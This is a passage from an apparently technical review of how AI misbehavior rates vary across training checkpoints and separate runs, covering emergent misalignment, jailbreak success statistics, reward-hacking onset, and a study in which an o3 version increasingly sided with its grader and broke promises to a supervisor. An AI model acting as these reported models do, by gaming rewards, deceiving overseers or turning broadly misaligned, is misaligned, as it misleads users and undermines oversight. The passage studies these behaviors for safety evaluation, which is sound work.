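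0.857 × (b/T)^0.445.

Sharing the first tenth of training removes about 31% of the difference, and sharing the first half removes 63%. For copies that separate with a tenth of the run left, the formula gives 82%, but this is an extrapolation, since no copies in the experiment separated later than 62.5% of the way through training. The formula must also understate the reduction near the end, because it gives 86% for copies that share the whole run, which are identical and should give 100%. The models were small and processed text one character at a time, and the measure concerns text prediction, so the percentages may not carry over to misbehavior in an assistant.

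The PolyPythias result is also limited by model size. Its largest models have 410 million parameters, and larger models from separate runs may be more alike. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models with different seeds during training. The models converged sharply and then diverged sharply. All but the smaller ones then slowly converged again, and larger models did so faster. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that the difference between separately trained models shrank by roughly a quarter to a third for each tenfold increase in size, depending on the model family. A kappa of 0.5 between seeds could therefore be too low for a model of current size. Greater similarity between seeds would help the case for checkpoints only if similarity within a run did not rise as well.

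Older evidence suggests that runs resemble each other in how they learn. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (2023) compared five runs using curves that track each run's progress on each test example. An example's curve in one run was typically closer to its curve in another run than to the curves of 99.93% of other examples. This gives some support for using a trend from one run to analyze another. However, examples differ so much in difficulty that two runs can easily show this level of similarity and still differ in ways that matter for a misbehavior rate.

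### Getting more variety from one run

Learning-rate decay makes late checkpoints alike, so raising the learning rate again should make them differ. *Snapshot Ensembles* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2017) applied this idea by dividing a run into cycles and saving a snapshot at the end of each. Every cycle began with a high learning rate, to move the network away from its current solution, and ended with a rate near zero, to let it settle.

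With an ordinary schedule, the last three of six snapshots made highly correlated predictions. The correlations were lower with the cyclic schedule, even though the snapshots had similar accuracy. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of photographs, a single large network had an error rate of 19.25%. Averaging ordinary snapshots did not improve on this, with an error rate of 19.30%, but averaging cyclic snapshots reduced it to 17.41%. In a test with a smaller network, the cyclic snapshots together performed about as well as two independently trained networks.

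Getting two networks' worth of variety from one training run is useful, but it is far from enough to justify treating every snapshot as a separate run. Fort and colleagues tested a related cyclic method with three cycles per run and found that independent runs still gave significantly more varied predictions. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, a 2026 review, attributes the limit to snapshots typically staying in one basin, a connected region of weights with low error. In Huang and colleagues' tests, however, most snapshots seemed to lie in different minima from the final network. In either case, a developer would have to plan the cycles before training. Pythia's checkpoints come from a single cosine decay, not repeated cycles.

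Ordinary checkpoints can still add useful variety in language models. Li and colleagues drew 64 answers to each math problem, either all from the final model or spread over eight checkpoints from its reinforcement learning. Using several checkpoints raised the chance of getting at least one correct answer by more than 19 percentage points on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and by more than 4 points on the 2025 one. The checkpoints could therefore solve different problems, but their overall success rates may have varied less than those of separate runs would.

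Lion, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *How Good is a Single Basin?*, challenged the assumption that staying in one basin rules out variety. They treated networks as sharing a basin if mixing their weights in any proportion gave a network about as accurate as the originals. The version of their experiment closest to ordinary checkpoints trained one network to completion, then held the learning rate constant and saved another copy after each further run's worth of training. They compared the average of five such copies with the average of five independent networks:

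| Test accuracy | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 93.01% | 73.44% |
| Five copies from one long run | 94.00% | 74.95% |
| Five independent networks | 94.43% | 78.15% |

On the easier task, the copies recovered about 70% of the gain from averaging, but on the harder one they recovered only about a third. They took as much computation as five full runs, far more than the closely spaced checkpoints of a normal run take.

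Lion and colleagues then trained networks within one basin to imitate independent networks from other basins. Averaging these imitators gave 77.56% accuracy on CIFAR-100, close to the 78.15% from averaging the independent networks, so one basin contains a group of networks that performs nearly as well. But the imitators were also more accurate individually than the independent networks, with a mean of 75.33%. Averaging added only 2.2 points for the imitators, compared with 4.7 for the independent networks, so the imitators differed less than their combined accuracy suggests. The procedure also requires training the independent networks first, which using checkpoints was meant to avoid.

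## Abrupt changes in behavior during training

If a model's behavior changes partway through a run, counting its checkpoints as separate models mixes behavior from before and after the change. The share that misbehaves then depends on when the change happened and when the developer saved the weights, and it may not match the misbehavior rate of any model that anyone would deploy. Gradual changes cause this problem too, but sudden ones are easier to miss because they can fall between two checkpoints.

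### Phase changes, trends and thresholds

A phase change is an abrupt shift in a model's behavior within a short stretch of training. One way to make "short" precise is to fit an S-shaped curve to the misbehavior rate p at step t:

p(t) = a + (b − a) / (1 + e^(−(t − c)/w)).

The rate starts near a, ends near b and is halfway between them at step c. The width w sets how long the change takes, with the middle 80% taking about 4.4w steps. In a run of Pythia's length, 143,000 steps, a width of 200 means that most of the change happens within 900 steps, which is a phase change. A width of 30,000 spreads it over almost the whole run, which is a trend, and there is no sharp boundary between the two.

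An analyst can't measure the duration of a change that is much shorter than the gap between checkpoints. If the rate is 1% at one checkpoint and 20% at the next, 10,000 steps later, it may have climbed steadily or jumped within 50 steps. Small samples can also make the rate appear to jump when it hasn't changed. With 100 episodes per checkpoint and a constant true rate of 5%, the measured difference between neighboring checkpoints has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points.

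A threshold can also make a steady change look abrupt. Suppose an automated judge scores each response from 0 to 100 for how well it fits human values, and an analyst counts scores below 30 as misbehavior. The scores at each checkpoint follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, and their mean falls at a constant rate from 80 to 20 over the run. The share of responses counted as misbehavior is 2% halfway through the run, 16% after two thirds and 84% at the end, so most of the increase comes in the last third.

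*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin et al., 2026) describes a similar dispute about abilities that appear suddenly in larger models. One camp believes models gain these abilities at a particular size, while the other attributes most of the jumps to tests that give no credit for a nearly correct answer. The usual check is to repeat the measurement with a continuous score. If the jump disappears, the all-or-nothing scoring probably produced it.

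That check can help explain a jump, but it doesn't make pooling the checkpoints valid. If the threshold marks an event with real consequences, such as an agent deleting a file, the later checkpoints do more harm than the earlier ones. A continuous score is mainly useful for earlier warning. In the example, the mean score had already fallen by 30 points when the misbehavior rate was still 2%.

### How the saving schedule changes the pooled rate

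Suppose a phase change raises the misbehavior rate from a to b, and a share s of the saved checkpoints comes from after it. The pooled rate is then

(1 − s) × a + s × b.

If half the checkpoints misbehave in 1% of episodes and the other half in 21%, the pooled rate is 11%, which is far from the rate of any model in the set. Testing each checkpoint on more episodes only makes the estimate of 11% more precise. Pooling can also mislead when the rate changes steadily. If it falls in a straight line from 10% to 2%, evenly spaced checkpoints average 6%, three times the rate of the finished model. In the judge-score example, evenly spaced checkpoints average about 18%, although the finished model misbehaves in 84% of episodes.

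The share s also depends on the developer's saving schedule. Pythia's schedule, for example, includes 11 checkpoints from before step 1,000, in the first 0.7% of training. These checkpoints are valuable to researchers because models change a lot early in training. In PolyPythias, van der Wal and colleagues found that models began to learn grammatical gender agreement between steps 100 and 1,000. At about the same time, the models shifted suddenly toward a strong preference for male words on a simple test of gender bias. Bias rose less sharply on a second test, which covers more varied stereotypes.

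This is one of the few published examples of an abrupt change in an undesirable behavior during pretraining. However, van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the large variance in their bias measures comes more from unreliable tests than from real differences in bias. The timing of the shift is therefore better evidence than the exact level of bias in any one model.

The share of checkpoints that show a behavior depends on the checkpoint schedule. A behavior that starts at step 1,000 and persists until the end of training would appear in 143 of Pythia's 154 checkpoints, or 93%. To save computation, van der Wal and colleagues evaluated only 27 checkpoints per run: the 11 earliest, step 1,000, and then every 10,000 steps from step 3,000 to step 143,000. The same behavior would appear in 16 of these, or 59%. The table adds two later starting points.

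| Behavior starts at step | Share of training still to come | Share of all 154 checkpoints | Share of the 27 evaluated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99% | 93% | 59% |
| 13,000 | 91% | 85% | 52% |
| 73,000 | 49% | 46% | 30% |

The finished model shows the behavior in every row, so its correct rate is always 100%. The problem arises only when an analyst discards the step numbers and counts checkpoints. Van der Wal and colleagues plotted their results against the training step, which avoids the problem.

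The error can also go in the other direction. A behavior that appears at step 1 and disappears just before step 1,000 would be present in 10 of the 154 checkpoints (6%) and 10 of the 27 (37%), but not in the finished model.

An analyst could weight each checkpoint by the number of training steps it represents. This removes the effect of the schedule and gives roughly the figures in the table's second column. But the result is still an average over training, and the developer wants to know about the final model.

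A better remedy is to drop all checkpoints from before the change, which is easier if the change comes at a similar point in every run. Van der Wal and colleagues found some evidence that it does. They fitted a statistical model that sorted each run's checkpoints into five states based on properties of the weights, such as their overall size and variance. In the 14-million-parameter models, the second transition between states came at about step 38,000, give or take 3,500 steps. Most runs at the other sizes also passed through the states in the same order and at similar times.

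Two of the ten runs with 410 million parameters were exceptions. Both returned to an earlier state, and their accuracy dropped suddenly. An analyst with only one of these runs could not have known that it was unusual. Van der Wal and colleagues also tried to predict final performance from the states in an unfinished run, but they needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to do so reliably.

When every run goes through the same change, the spread across checkpoints is also a poor guide to the spread across runs. If ten runs of the same recipe with different seeds all develop a behavior at step 1,000, all ten finished models will have it, but each run's checkpoints will include some with the behavior and some without it.

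### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is the clearest case of this problem for misbehavior. The term refers to a model behaving badly on unrelated topics after being fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples. Researchers first reported it in 2025, after training OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model sometimes said it wanted to harm people or take over the world when asked questions unrelated to programming.

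In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested how common this is and when it starts. They fine-tuned 12 open models, with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, on 5,400 examples of insecure code, and fine-tuned another copy of each on secure code as a control. They repeated this with a second seed for all but one model.

To measure misalignment, Schreiber and Goldstein asked each model to complete each of 240 sentences three times, on subjects such as deception, violence and self-preservation. Another AI model scored the completions from 0 to 10, with 10 meaning fully aligned. The researchers counted a model as misaligned if its average score was significantly lower than that of its secure-code control.

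Only two of the 12 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned with both seeds, and three more did so with one. This suggests that the outcome can depend on chance, but the significance test exaggerates the difference between seeds. For Llama-3.1-70B, the gap from the control was 2.06 points with one seed and 0.99 with the other, and the smaller gap just missed significance (p = 0.051). For the base version of DeepSeek-V3.1, the gaps were 2.29 and 1.34 points, and the reported p-values imply a standard error of about one point for each, so that model's two seeds may not differ at all.

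Schreiber and Goldstein also tested intermediate checkpoints from each fine-tuning run, which lasted about 40 steps. They looked for the last "safe" step, the latest checkpoint that was not significantly worse than its control. For Qwen3-235B, this was step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other, although the two finished models were nearly equally misaligned, with gaps of 1.02 and 1.21 points.

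Suppose a developer had saved ten checkpoints from each of these runs, one every four steps. Every checkpoint after the last safe step is misaligned by definition, so at least four of the ten would be misaligned in one run and at least seven in the other. The difference mainly reflects how early the misalignment began, although the pooled shares would make the second run appear to have turned out much worse.

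The two seeds of DeepSeek-V3.1 show the reverse. Both had their last safe checkpoint at step 8, so their pooled shares would be similar, but their final gaps were 3.06 and 4.42 points.

The timing also depended heavily on the training data. When Schreiber and Goldstein replaced the code with reckless medical advice, all 12 models became misaligned. Eleven had their last safe checkpoint at step 4 or earlier, and the twelfth had no safe checkpoint. At least nine of the same ten checkpoints from each run would count as misaligned.

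Some of these changes may have been gradual. Even if the gap between a model and its control grows steadily, it first becomes statistically significant at one particular step. With four times as many independent responses, a gap half as large would be significant, so the change would appear to start earlier. The evidence for a real phase change is stronger for one seed of DeepSeek-V3.1, whose gap stayed near zero until step 8 and then widened sharply.

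A model may also start to change before ordinary prompts reveal it. Schreiber and Goldstein gave some models instructions meant to bring out bad behavior, such as telling them to be malicious. Under three such instructions, the Qwen3-235B checkpoint that had seemed safe gave misaligned answers 43–48% of the time, much closer to the fully trained model (52–53%) than to the secure-code control (21–27%). The safe DeepSeek-V3.1 checkpoint stayed closer to its control. When told to be evil, it gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, compared with 36% for the control and 74% for the fully trained model. The point at which a run seems to turn bad therefore depends partly on the tasks used to test it.

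### Doubts about the sudden shift

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) questioned how robust emergent misalignment is. They fine-tuned one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, on risky financial advice, then on sound advice, then on risky advice again. They also ran the sequence starting with sound advice. They collected 50 responses to each of eight harmless questions and counted a response as misaligned if an AI judge scored it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

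The risky advice did make the model broadly misaligned, as in earlier work. Recovery at first seemed even more sudden, but this effect largely disappeared once Rao and colleagues matched the lengths of the sound and risky answers. In the original data, the sound answers were much longer. About 40 of them brought a large drop in misalignment, and the model then stayed aligned when training returned to the risky advice. With matched lengths, risky advice could misalign the model again.

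Earlier work had reported that the fine-tuned weights change direction sharply around the time misalignment appears. Rao and colleagues also looked for this change, comparing the direction in which the weights moved over the five steps before and after each point in training. The change in direction spiked near step 200 of the first phase, but the spike did not coincide with the rise in misaligned responses or recur in later phases. The direction kept fluctuating whether the model was getting better or worse.

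This is good evidence that a jump in a judged misbehavior rate can have a superficial cause, but weaker evidence that behavior changes gradually. The study covers one model, and a sudden change in behavior might not show up in the measure Rao and colleagues used. The results also do not contradict Schreiber and Goldstein's main finding, since both studies reproduced emergent misalignment.

Whether the cause of an abrupt change is deep or superficial matters little for pooling checkpoints. If checkpoints from before and after a change in response length have different misbehavior rates, their average describes neither group. The cause matters more for predicting the next run, because a small change to the data format could remove the effect or bring it back.

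### When runs split into groups

A phase change may happen in some runs of a training recipe but not others. The finished models then fall into separate groups, as in the lottery world, and the checkpoints from a single run may all belong to one group.

Zhao and colleagues found such groups by training many small models. In one experiment, they trained 200 models at each of several sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, changing only the seed, and then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models split into one group that mostly succeeded and another that mostly failed.

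As model size increased, the share of successful seeds rose fairly gradually, but the most common outcome changed abruptly from failure to success. A researcher who trained one model per size could therefore see a sudden jump even though the underlying odds had changed much less. Similarly, if a change to a training recipe raised the chance of a badly behaved model from 40% to 60%, comparing one run from before the change with one from after it could suggest that the change had no effect, caused the misbehavior or eliminated it.

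Thresholds do not fully explain the split. The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced the all-or-nothing accuracy score with a continuous one based on how badly the model predicted the hardest token in each answer.

They found a similar split in a pretrained language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. Training it from scratch many times would have cost too much, so they replaced its final attention layer and output layer with random weights. They did this 80 times and trained each copy further on a mix of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The results depended on the mix:

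- With 5% MMLU questions, most copies scored near zero because they did not answer in the required format.
- With 10%, the copies split into one group near zero and another at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options.
- With more than 20%, all 80 copies scored around 25% or higher.

At the 10% mix, the split was also statistically significant with a continuous measure of error. A slightly larger model, with 1.5 billion parameters, did not split in accuracy at that mix, and all its copies scored around 25% or higher.

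The 80 copies shared most of their starting weights, so they are not fully independent runs. The experiment also measured whether models could follow a test format, which is very different from deception or sabotage. Still, it shows that the same training recipe can produce sharply different models by chance, and that this can depend on a modest change in the data. Zhao and colleagues studied jumps between sizes and seeds, not between checkpoints, so their results are better evidence about a run's final behavior than about when that behavior changes during training.

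In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) followed small models through training as they learned to turn statements into questions. The training examples fitted both the correct English rule, which moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, and a shortcut that moves whichever auxiliary verb comes first. Qin and colleagues trained 50 seeds on each of several data mixes, saved a checkpoint every 2,000 steps, and tested the models on sentences for which only the correct rule works.

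All the runs did equally well on examples like those in the training data. On the new sentences, the stable runs ended near either 0% or 100% accuracy, meaning that each had settled on one rule. With some data mixes, different seeds settled on different rules. Other runs never settled, and their accuracy swung between checkpoints.

Once a run has settled on one rule, its late checkpoints show only that rule. A run that has not settled is more informative, because its checkpoints show that the training recipe can produce both behaviors. But the proportion of its checkpoints that follow the shortcut reflects how long that run spends following it, not the proportion of runs that end up following it.

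Qin and colleagues measured instability by averaging the absolute change in accuracy between neighboring checkpoints. This average detects repeated swings but doesn't distinguish a phase change from a trend. Over 150 intervals, a single jump from 0% to 100% and a steady climb from 0% to 100% both average 0.67 percentage points per interval. A developer looking for phase changes should also check the largest change between any two neighboring checkpoints.

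### A trend during reinforcement learning

Behavior can also keep drifting in one direction through a late stage of training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) found this in a version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 during reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's attempts at tasks and training reinforces the attempts that score well. This run aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

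Højmark and colleagues tested whether the model was learning to please the grader instead of doing what its users or developers wanted. These aims usually lead to the same behavior, so the researchers created a conflict between them. They fine-tuned one copy of a checkpoint on invented documents, such as articles and memos, which said that the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents that said the reverse. If each copy used the style that its documents said the grader preferred, the model was putting the grader's preferences ahead of the users'.

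The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), covers four checkpoints from early to late in the run. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader trended upward, whether the grader was set against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set two of those three alternatives against each other. The upward trend was clear and nearly continuous on two of the four evaluations the paper examines most closely, and mixed on the other two.

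In another test, of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it could complete its task only by using that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise after reading documents about what the grader rewards.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
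| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Pooling the two checkpoints would give an average difference of 47 points, about three times the early checkpoint's difference and far below the late one's. It would also hide the finding most useful to a developer, that the model's honesty had come to depend much more on what it believed the grader wanted.

Two checkpoints are too few to show whether this dependence grew steadily or appeared in a phase change, and even the four used for coding style have long gaps between them. Højmark and colleagues also note that all their evidence for the increase comes from one run of one model family.

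## How much safety behavior differs between separate training runs

Separate runs of one recipe can produce models that misbehave about equally often but on different prompts. In the most thorough test so far, on models with 1 billion parameters, the jailbreak success rate averaged 53%, with a standard deviation of about 3.4 percentage points across runs. Checkpoints would have to show a similar spread to stand in for separate runs. There is much less evidence on how deception, reward hacking and harmful actions by agents vary between runs.

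### Average benchmark scores

Earlier work on repeated runs mostly measured capabilities. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten models with 7 billion parameters on the same 210 billion tokens in the same order, changing only the starting weights. They saved 21 checkpoints per run, calculated the standard deviation of the ten scores at each checkpoint, and averaged the results. The average was 0.21 points on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, and 1.11 points on HumanEval, or slightly less than two of its 164 programming problems.

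The spread among the finished models was a little different, at 0.12 points on HellaSwag and 1.75 on HumanEval. These figures also leave out the effect of data order, which a new seed normally changes but which was the same in every run. Still, they suggest that training a 7-billion-parameter model once gives a fairly representative average score.

That doesn't establish how much safety behavior differs between runs. Models with equal scores can fail in different ways, and an assistant's refusals also depend on post-training, which these models did not have.

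### Which jailbreaks succeed

Chang and colleagues compared the 150 post-trained models described earlier, whose 25 recipes differ only in their pretraining data. They calculated how often each model failed to refuse each jailbreak prompt, then correlated these per-prompt rates between every pair of models.

With 20 responses per prompt, sampling noise would keep the correlation between even two identical models below 1, so the researchers applied the Spearman correction described earlier. In a check on twelve models trained with the same recipe, the reliabilities were about 0.945. Dividing by 0.945 raises the average correlation between models from different pretraining runs from 0.767 to about 0.81. For models from the same pretraining run, the correction raised the average from 0.930 to 0.984.

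The table shows the results for all 25 recipes. The middle column covers prompts that the first model failed to refuse at least 90% of the time, and gives the share that the second model also failed to refuse at least 90% of the time. The last column covers attack templates, which are reusable texts that attackers wrap around a harmful request. It shows how often two templates that were 10 to 20 points apart on one model ranked in the opposite order on the other.

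| What the two models share | Corrected correlation | Reliable jailbreaks that carry over | Template leads that reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe and pretraining run, but not post-training seed | 0.984 | 75.0% | 2.2% |
| Recipe only | 0.811 | 60.9% | 25.3% |
| Neither recipe nor pretraining run | 0.779 | 58.7% | 26.6% |

Most of the drop in agreement comes from changing the pretraining run, and changing the pretraining data as well makes little further difference. The three correlations ranked in the same order in all 25 recipes.

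Much of the 0.811 correlation arises because nearly all the models tend to refuse the plainest harmful requests and comply with harmful requests in the strongest templates. Chang and colleagues removed these shared effects for 1,212 prompts, each combining one of 300 requests with one of 91 templates. They estimated the average effect of every template and every request on each model, subtracted both, and correlated what was left between models. The correlation stayed at 0.946 for models from the same pretraining run but fell to 0.421 for models from different runs of the same recipe.

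The weak points found by testing one model may not be the same in a model from another run of the same recipe. The template that worked best on one model was also the best on the other in only 27% of such pairs, compared with 67% when only the post-training seed differed. Using a model's pattern of weak points, the researchers could pick out the other model from the same pretraining run among 75 candidates every time, and 98% of the time with only 50 random prompts.

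Separate runs still share many weaknesses. A typical model reliably failed on about 22% of the prompts. If runs failed independently, only about 22% of one model's reliable jailbreaks would also work on a model from another run, but 60.9% did. A developer who uses a model from a second run to check the work of the first would therefore get some protection, but much less than if the two failed independently.

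### How often jailbreaks succeed

The correlations don't show whether one model fails more often overall. If one model failed to refuse 5 percentage points more often than another on every prompt, their correlation would still be 1. A developer estimating a misbehavior rate needs to know how much the average over all prompts varies between training runs.

Chang and colleagues therefore divided the variance of the models' average rates into three parts. The shares in the table are corrected for errors by the AI judge that labeled the responses, but the standard deviations are on the judge's original scale.

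| Source of variation | Share of variance | 95% interval | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe (pretraining data) | 49% | 12–70% | 3.5 points |
| Pretraining run within a recipe | 32% | 16–59% | 2.7 points |
| Post-training seed within a pretraining run | 19% | 11–37% | 2.1 points |

Pretraining data had little effect on which jailbreaks succeeded, but it accounted for about half of the variation in how often they succeeded. The intervals are wide, so the exact shares are uncertain.

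A developer who has settled on a recipe can ignore the first row. Of the variance that remains, the pretraining run accounts for 32 / (32 + 19), or about 63%. A developer who kept one base model and repeated only the post-training would therefore miss more than half of the variance between full runs.

The 63% estimate is uncertain. The variance from pretraining runs exceeds the variance from post-training seeds by 3.1 squared points, with a 95% interval from −0.6 to 6.9, so the two could be equal. When a second AI judge labels the responses, the recipe's share of the total variance falls to 23%, but the pretraining run still accounts for about 64% of the variance within a recipe. On harmless prompts, where refusing is the mistake, it accounts for about 82%.

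The precision of a recipe's estimated average depends on how many of each kind of run a developer has. With B pretraining runs and P post-training seeds for each, the squared standard error is

(variance between pretraining runs) / B + (variance between post-training seeds) / (B × P).

One model gives a standard error of 3.44 points. Post-training the same base model four times reduces this only to 2.93, because every copy shares the same pretraining run. Two pretraining runs with one post-training seed each reduce it to 2.43, and three reduce it to 1.99. By the same formula, reaching 1 point would take 12 such runs.

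These errors are large compared with the differences between recipes. When Chang and colleagues compared two recipes using one model from each, 23.4% of the comparisons ranked the recipes in the opposite order from their six-model averages.

The 3.44 points are also an estimate of the weight-level standard deviation in the two-level model, since a fresh run would change both the pretraining and the post-training. Its square, Var(p), is about 0.0012. With an average rate of 53%, the episode-level variance is about 0.25, roughly 210 times as large. If each copy of one model gets a random prompt from the set, weight-level variation contributes more than episode-level variation to the variance of the total number of successful jailbreaks once there are more than about 210 copies. With 1,000 copies, that total would have a standard deviation of about 38, compared with 16 if every run had the same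 rate.

The results suggest that safety behavior is fairly similar across training runs, rather than varying widely by chance. After correction for the judge's errors, the 150 models' average rates ranged from 21% to 36%, so no run produced a model that always refused or one that never refused. But 75 pretraining runs are too few to rule out a rare bad outcome, and the standard deviation describes only ordinary variation.

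### Repeating a run with the same seed

Most of these differences appear even when the seed stays the same. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed, and the corrected correlation across the three versions averaged 0.844. For that recipe, the correlation averaged 0.814 across runs with different seeds and 0.985 across models from a single pretraining run. Reusing the seed closed only about 18% of the gap between those two averages.

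Runs with the same seed and code separated almost at once. In a short test, their weights differed after the first step. In the first full rerun, by step 2,500 of 69,369, the new weights were 86% as far from the original ones as the weights of runs with different seeds were from each other, and by the end they were 94% as far. On harmless prompts, models from the same seed agreed slightly less than models from different seeds (0.819 and 0.851), so the small benefit of sharing a seed may not extend to other behavior.

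Post-training was much more repeatable than pretraining, where tiny numerical differences led to a substantially different model. Repeating post-training from the same base model with the same seed, changing only how the processors divided the work, gave a corrected correlation of 0.9999. The resulting numerical differences had almost no effect on which jailbreaks worked.

This means a developer can't recreate a model with the same weak points from a recorded seed. Repeating a run with the same seed can also show how runs vary.

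### How far the results carry

The study compares pretraining runs and post-training seeds, not checkpoints. The correlation of 0.984 is for models built on the same base weights. Models built on two late checkpoints would start from slightly different weights, so they might agree less, but the study doesn't measure how much less. For checkpoints to stand in for finished models from other runs, models built on two of them would have to correlate at about 0.81 after identical post-training, and their overall rates would need a standard deviation of about 3.4 points.

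The models are also small. Models from the same pretraining run agreed more closely than models from different runs, by 0.20 at 150 million parameters, 0.21 at 300 million and 0.17 at 1 billion. The three sizes tested cover too narrow a range to predict what would happen at hundreds of billions of parameters.

The main judge, an AI classifier called WildGuard, counted 52.8% of responses as failures to refuse, but after human checks Chang and colleagues put the figure at 27.8%. Nearly all of its errors were refusals labeled as compliance. If the same correction applies to every model, the standard deviation falls from 3.44 points to about 1.8. The judge's errors don't seem to have caused the difference between pretraining runs, though. When two of the researchers labeled responses from four models by hand, models from the same run again agreed more closely than models from different runs.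 The gap in uncorrected correlation was 0.156 with their labels and 0.203 with the judge's.

All 150 models had the same safety training data. When the researchers replaced it with other public safety data, models built on the same pretraining run correlated at 0.558 across the two versions, compared with 0.811 for different runs with the same safety data. The average rate on the judge's scale also fell, from 49% to 25% for the recipe they studied most closely. The choice of safety data can therefore matter much more than which pretraining run a model is built on. This doesn't change the estimate of variation within a recipe, because post-training data is part of the recipe.

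### Repeated fine-tuning

Studies of larger models usually repeat only the fine-tuning, because it costs much less than pretraining. They therefore measure only part of the variation between full runs.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two open models on ordinary instructions with the safety-related questions removed. They repeated each fine-tuning run with five seeds and scored harmfulness as the share of 440 unsafe requests that the model fulfilled. In the most extreme case, a model with 1 billion parameters scored from 0.73 to 0.82, depending on the seed, after four passes through the data.

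Some of that 9-point range comes from randomness in generating the responses rather than from the seed. If every response had the same 78% chance of fulfilling the request, this randomness alone would give a standard deviation of 2 points, and five scores would typically span almost 5 points. Fraser and colleagues also chose this case because it was the most extreme. The conclusion that fine-tuning made the models less safe is better supported, because it held for both models and both sets of instructions.

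In other experiments, the seed made less difference. *DACE* (2026) reports results from three seeds for each of two safety-training methods on a 7-billion-parameter model. On two sets of jailbreak prompts, the standard deviation across seeds ranged from 0.13 to 0.75 points. With only three seeds, however, the true standard deviation could be several times larger.

*Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) reports that training a larger model, with 27 billion parameters, to answer in a different style had the side effect of increasing stereotyped answers. The increase was 0.57 points with one seed, 1.24 with another, and between those two values with a third. Testing one checkpoint twice changed its score by only 0.013 points, so repeated testing would not have revealed this spread.

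A standard deviation can also hide an occasional failed run. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned open models with 21 to 36 billion parameters to reason in Greek. They trained one configuration with three seeds, and the resulting models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a reasoning test. The low-scoring model also failed to give its answer in the requested format on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the others. All three reasoned in Greek with equal consistency, so one behavior can be stable across seeds while another fails in one of them.

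The test did not involve safety, but a developer would worry about seeing the same pattern in safety behavior, with two similar models and one clear exception. Kirouane and Petrocheilos suggest that roughly one run in three fails this way, but one failure in three runs is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 91%. The experiments on emergent misalignment raise the same concern about differences between runs, since three of the 12 models became misaligned with only one of two seeds.

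### Reward hacking and deception

Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in the way training scores a model's work, such as tampering with the tests that check its code. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied the onset of reward hacking during reinforcement learning, defined as the first step at which at least half of the model's attempts exploited a loophole. It covered 325 runs of 33 recipes, using models with 600 million and 4 billion parameters on programming problems with known loopholes.

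The onset varied widely between repeated runs. Deng and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model with ten seeds for each of eight recipes. They repeatedly split each recipe's ten runs into two groups of five and used the median onset in one group to predict the median in the other. These predictions were off by an average of 23.5%. If onsets follow a bell curve, an error of that size implies that the standard deviation between single runs is roughly 40% of the typical onset.

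Because the timing of onset varies between runs, how much the finished models from one recipe differ can depend heavily on when training stops. If a developer stopped training near the median onset, about half the runs would end up hacking in most attempts and half would not. If the developer trained much longer, nearly every run might end up hacking in most attempts. The experiment deliberately used tasks with loopholes, so it doesn't show how often reward hacking would appear in ordinary training.

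The faithfulness of reasoning, meaning whether a model's behavior actually depends on the reasoning it writes out, has also varied between repeated reinforcement learning runs. *Why2Speak* (2026) compares a training objective that rewards accuracy with one that also targets faithfulness, using three seeds for each. For the accuracy objective, even the sign of the measured effect changed between seeds, and the runs differed from one another more than the two objectives did. A developer with one run of each could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about which objective worked better.

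Chang and colleagues repeated both pretraining and post-training to study refusals, but no published study appears to have done so for deception or harmful actions by agents. For example, the increase in grader-pleasing that Højmark and colleagues found comes from a single run. Developers therefore have no measurement of how much these behaviors vary between full runs to compare with how much they vary across checkpoints.

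## What pooling checkpoints does to the variance estimate

Pooling means treating the checkpoints of one run as separate models and computing one mean and one spread from them. If the misbehavior rate has no trend over those checkpoints and the measurements are accurate, the pooled spread is, on average, smaller than the spread between finished models from separate runs. This is because anything that raises or lowers the rate equally across a whole run doesn't appear in the differences between its checkpoints. Trends and measurement noise increase the pooled spread and can make it too large.

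### Splitting the rate into three parts

Suppose a researcher could train a recipe as many times as they liked. The true misbehavior rate of run r at checkpoint t would be

p_rt = m(t) + a_r + u_rt.

The three parts are:

- m(t), the trend, which is the average rate at that point in training over all the runs the recipe could produce;
- a_r, the run effect, which is the amount by which run r stays above or below the trend throughout, with variance A across runs;
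- u_rt, the fluctuation, which is a temporary departure from the run's own level, with variance U.

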